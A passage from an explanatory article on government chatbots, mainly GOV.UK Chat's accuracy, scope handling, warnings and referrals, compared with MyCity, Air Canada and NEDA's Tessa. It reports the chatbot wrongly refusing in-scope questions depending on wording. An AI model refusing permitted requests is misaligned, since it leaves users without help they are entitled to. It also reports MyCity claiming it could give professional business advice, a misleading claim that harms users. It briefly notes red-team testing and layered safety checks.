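The UK's Government Digital Service has published more useful figures. Its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions using the guidance on the government's website. The second round of public testing, announced in the service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), was for people running businesses, much as MyCity was.

In the chatbot's first test, in 2023, nearly 70% of surveyed users found it useful, but its answers were not accurate enough for the website. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service reported a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team did not open the chatbot to the general public at that stage.

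The two later pilots had more than 10,000 users, who asked about 26,500 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% early on to 90%, and attributes the rise to both the service's own engineering and better models. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer. The graders were strict, and many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than false.

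Some answers were missing because the chatbot wrongly refused questions depending on how they were worded, as in New York. In response, the team let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, so that users could explain what they meant instead of being told that the subject wasn't covered.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the chatbot handles requests at the edge of its scope. A language model first sorts each message into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. Each category has its own type of response, and the response to a request for advice is meant to offer the user another way forward. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page. A separate check blocks inappropriate questions,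 and another examines each answer before the user receives it. According to a record from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, this final check also looks for advice that the earlier steps missed.

This comes closer to graceful failure than anything MyCity did, but the published figures don't show how often the chatbot wrongly answered out-of-scope questions. The chatbot did resist all 508 deliberate attempts to trick it into harmful or inappropriate replies, but those attempts didn't test how it handles honest questions just outside the guidance.

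The service opened to all users of the government's app on 26 March 2026. By mid-May it had handled more than 15,000 questions and performed as well as it had in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If 10,000 of those questions were in scope, about 900 answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete, and another 1,200 questions would have gone unanswered. MyCity became notorious for only a handful of errors, though it presumably made many more that nobody published.

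### Warnings, links and people

After the investigation, MyCity's page told visitors to double-check every answer and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The city could have fixed this contradiction by putting the warning in the system prompt. But the city had built the chatbot to explain business rules and then warned business owners not to rely on its explanations, which was a harder problem.

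Trust in an organisation can also lead people to discount its warnings. In the first GOV.UK test, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the government's website. Later users expected accuracy warnings and liked being able to check the sources. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) warns that the tool can confidently give false information, and every answer includes links to the pages it draws on.

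Those links are useful to anyone who follows them. But a warning that appears with every answer doesn't show which answers are doubtful, so a wrong answer still sounds confident. The Air Canada chatbot that Moffatt used also linked to the right page, but the link didn't prevent the mistake or protect the airline from liability. A partial answer that identifies what is missing is more helpful because the user then knows which point to check.

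Some questions need a person who can look at the user's own records. Pilot users of GOV.UK Chat wanted to speak to an adviser who could do this, which the service does not offer. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to the right department. In the comments under the launch announcement, one person asked for help because they couldn't link a visa to an online account. Published guidance can't resolve a problem like that, and a chatbot that detects this must still have somewhere to send the user.

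NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline just as it promoted Tessa. The helpline had run for more than 20 years, and officials cited rising demand, long waits and legal liability, according to Fortune (2023). Former workers said the real reason was their union. NEDA later said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions, and denied that the chatbot was meant to provide the same human connection. Once the helpline had closed, Tessa could not have referred Maxwell to anyone there, even if it had detected that her question was outside its domain.
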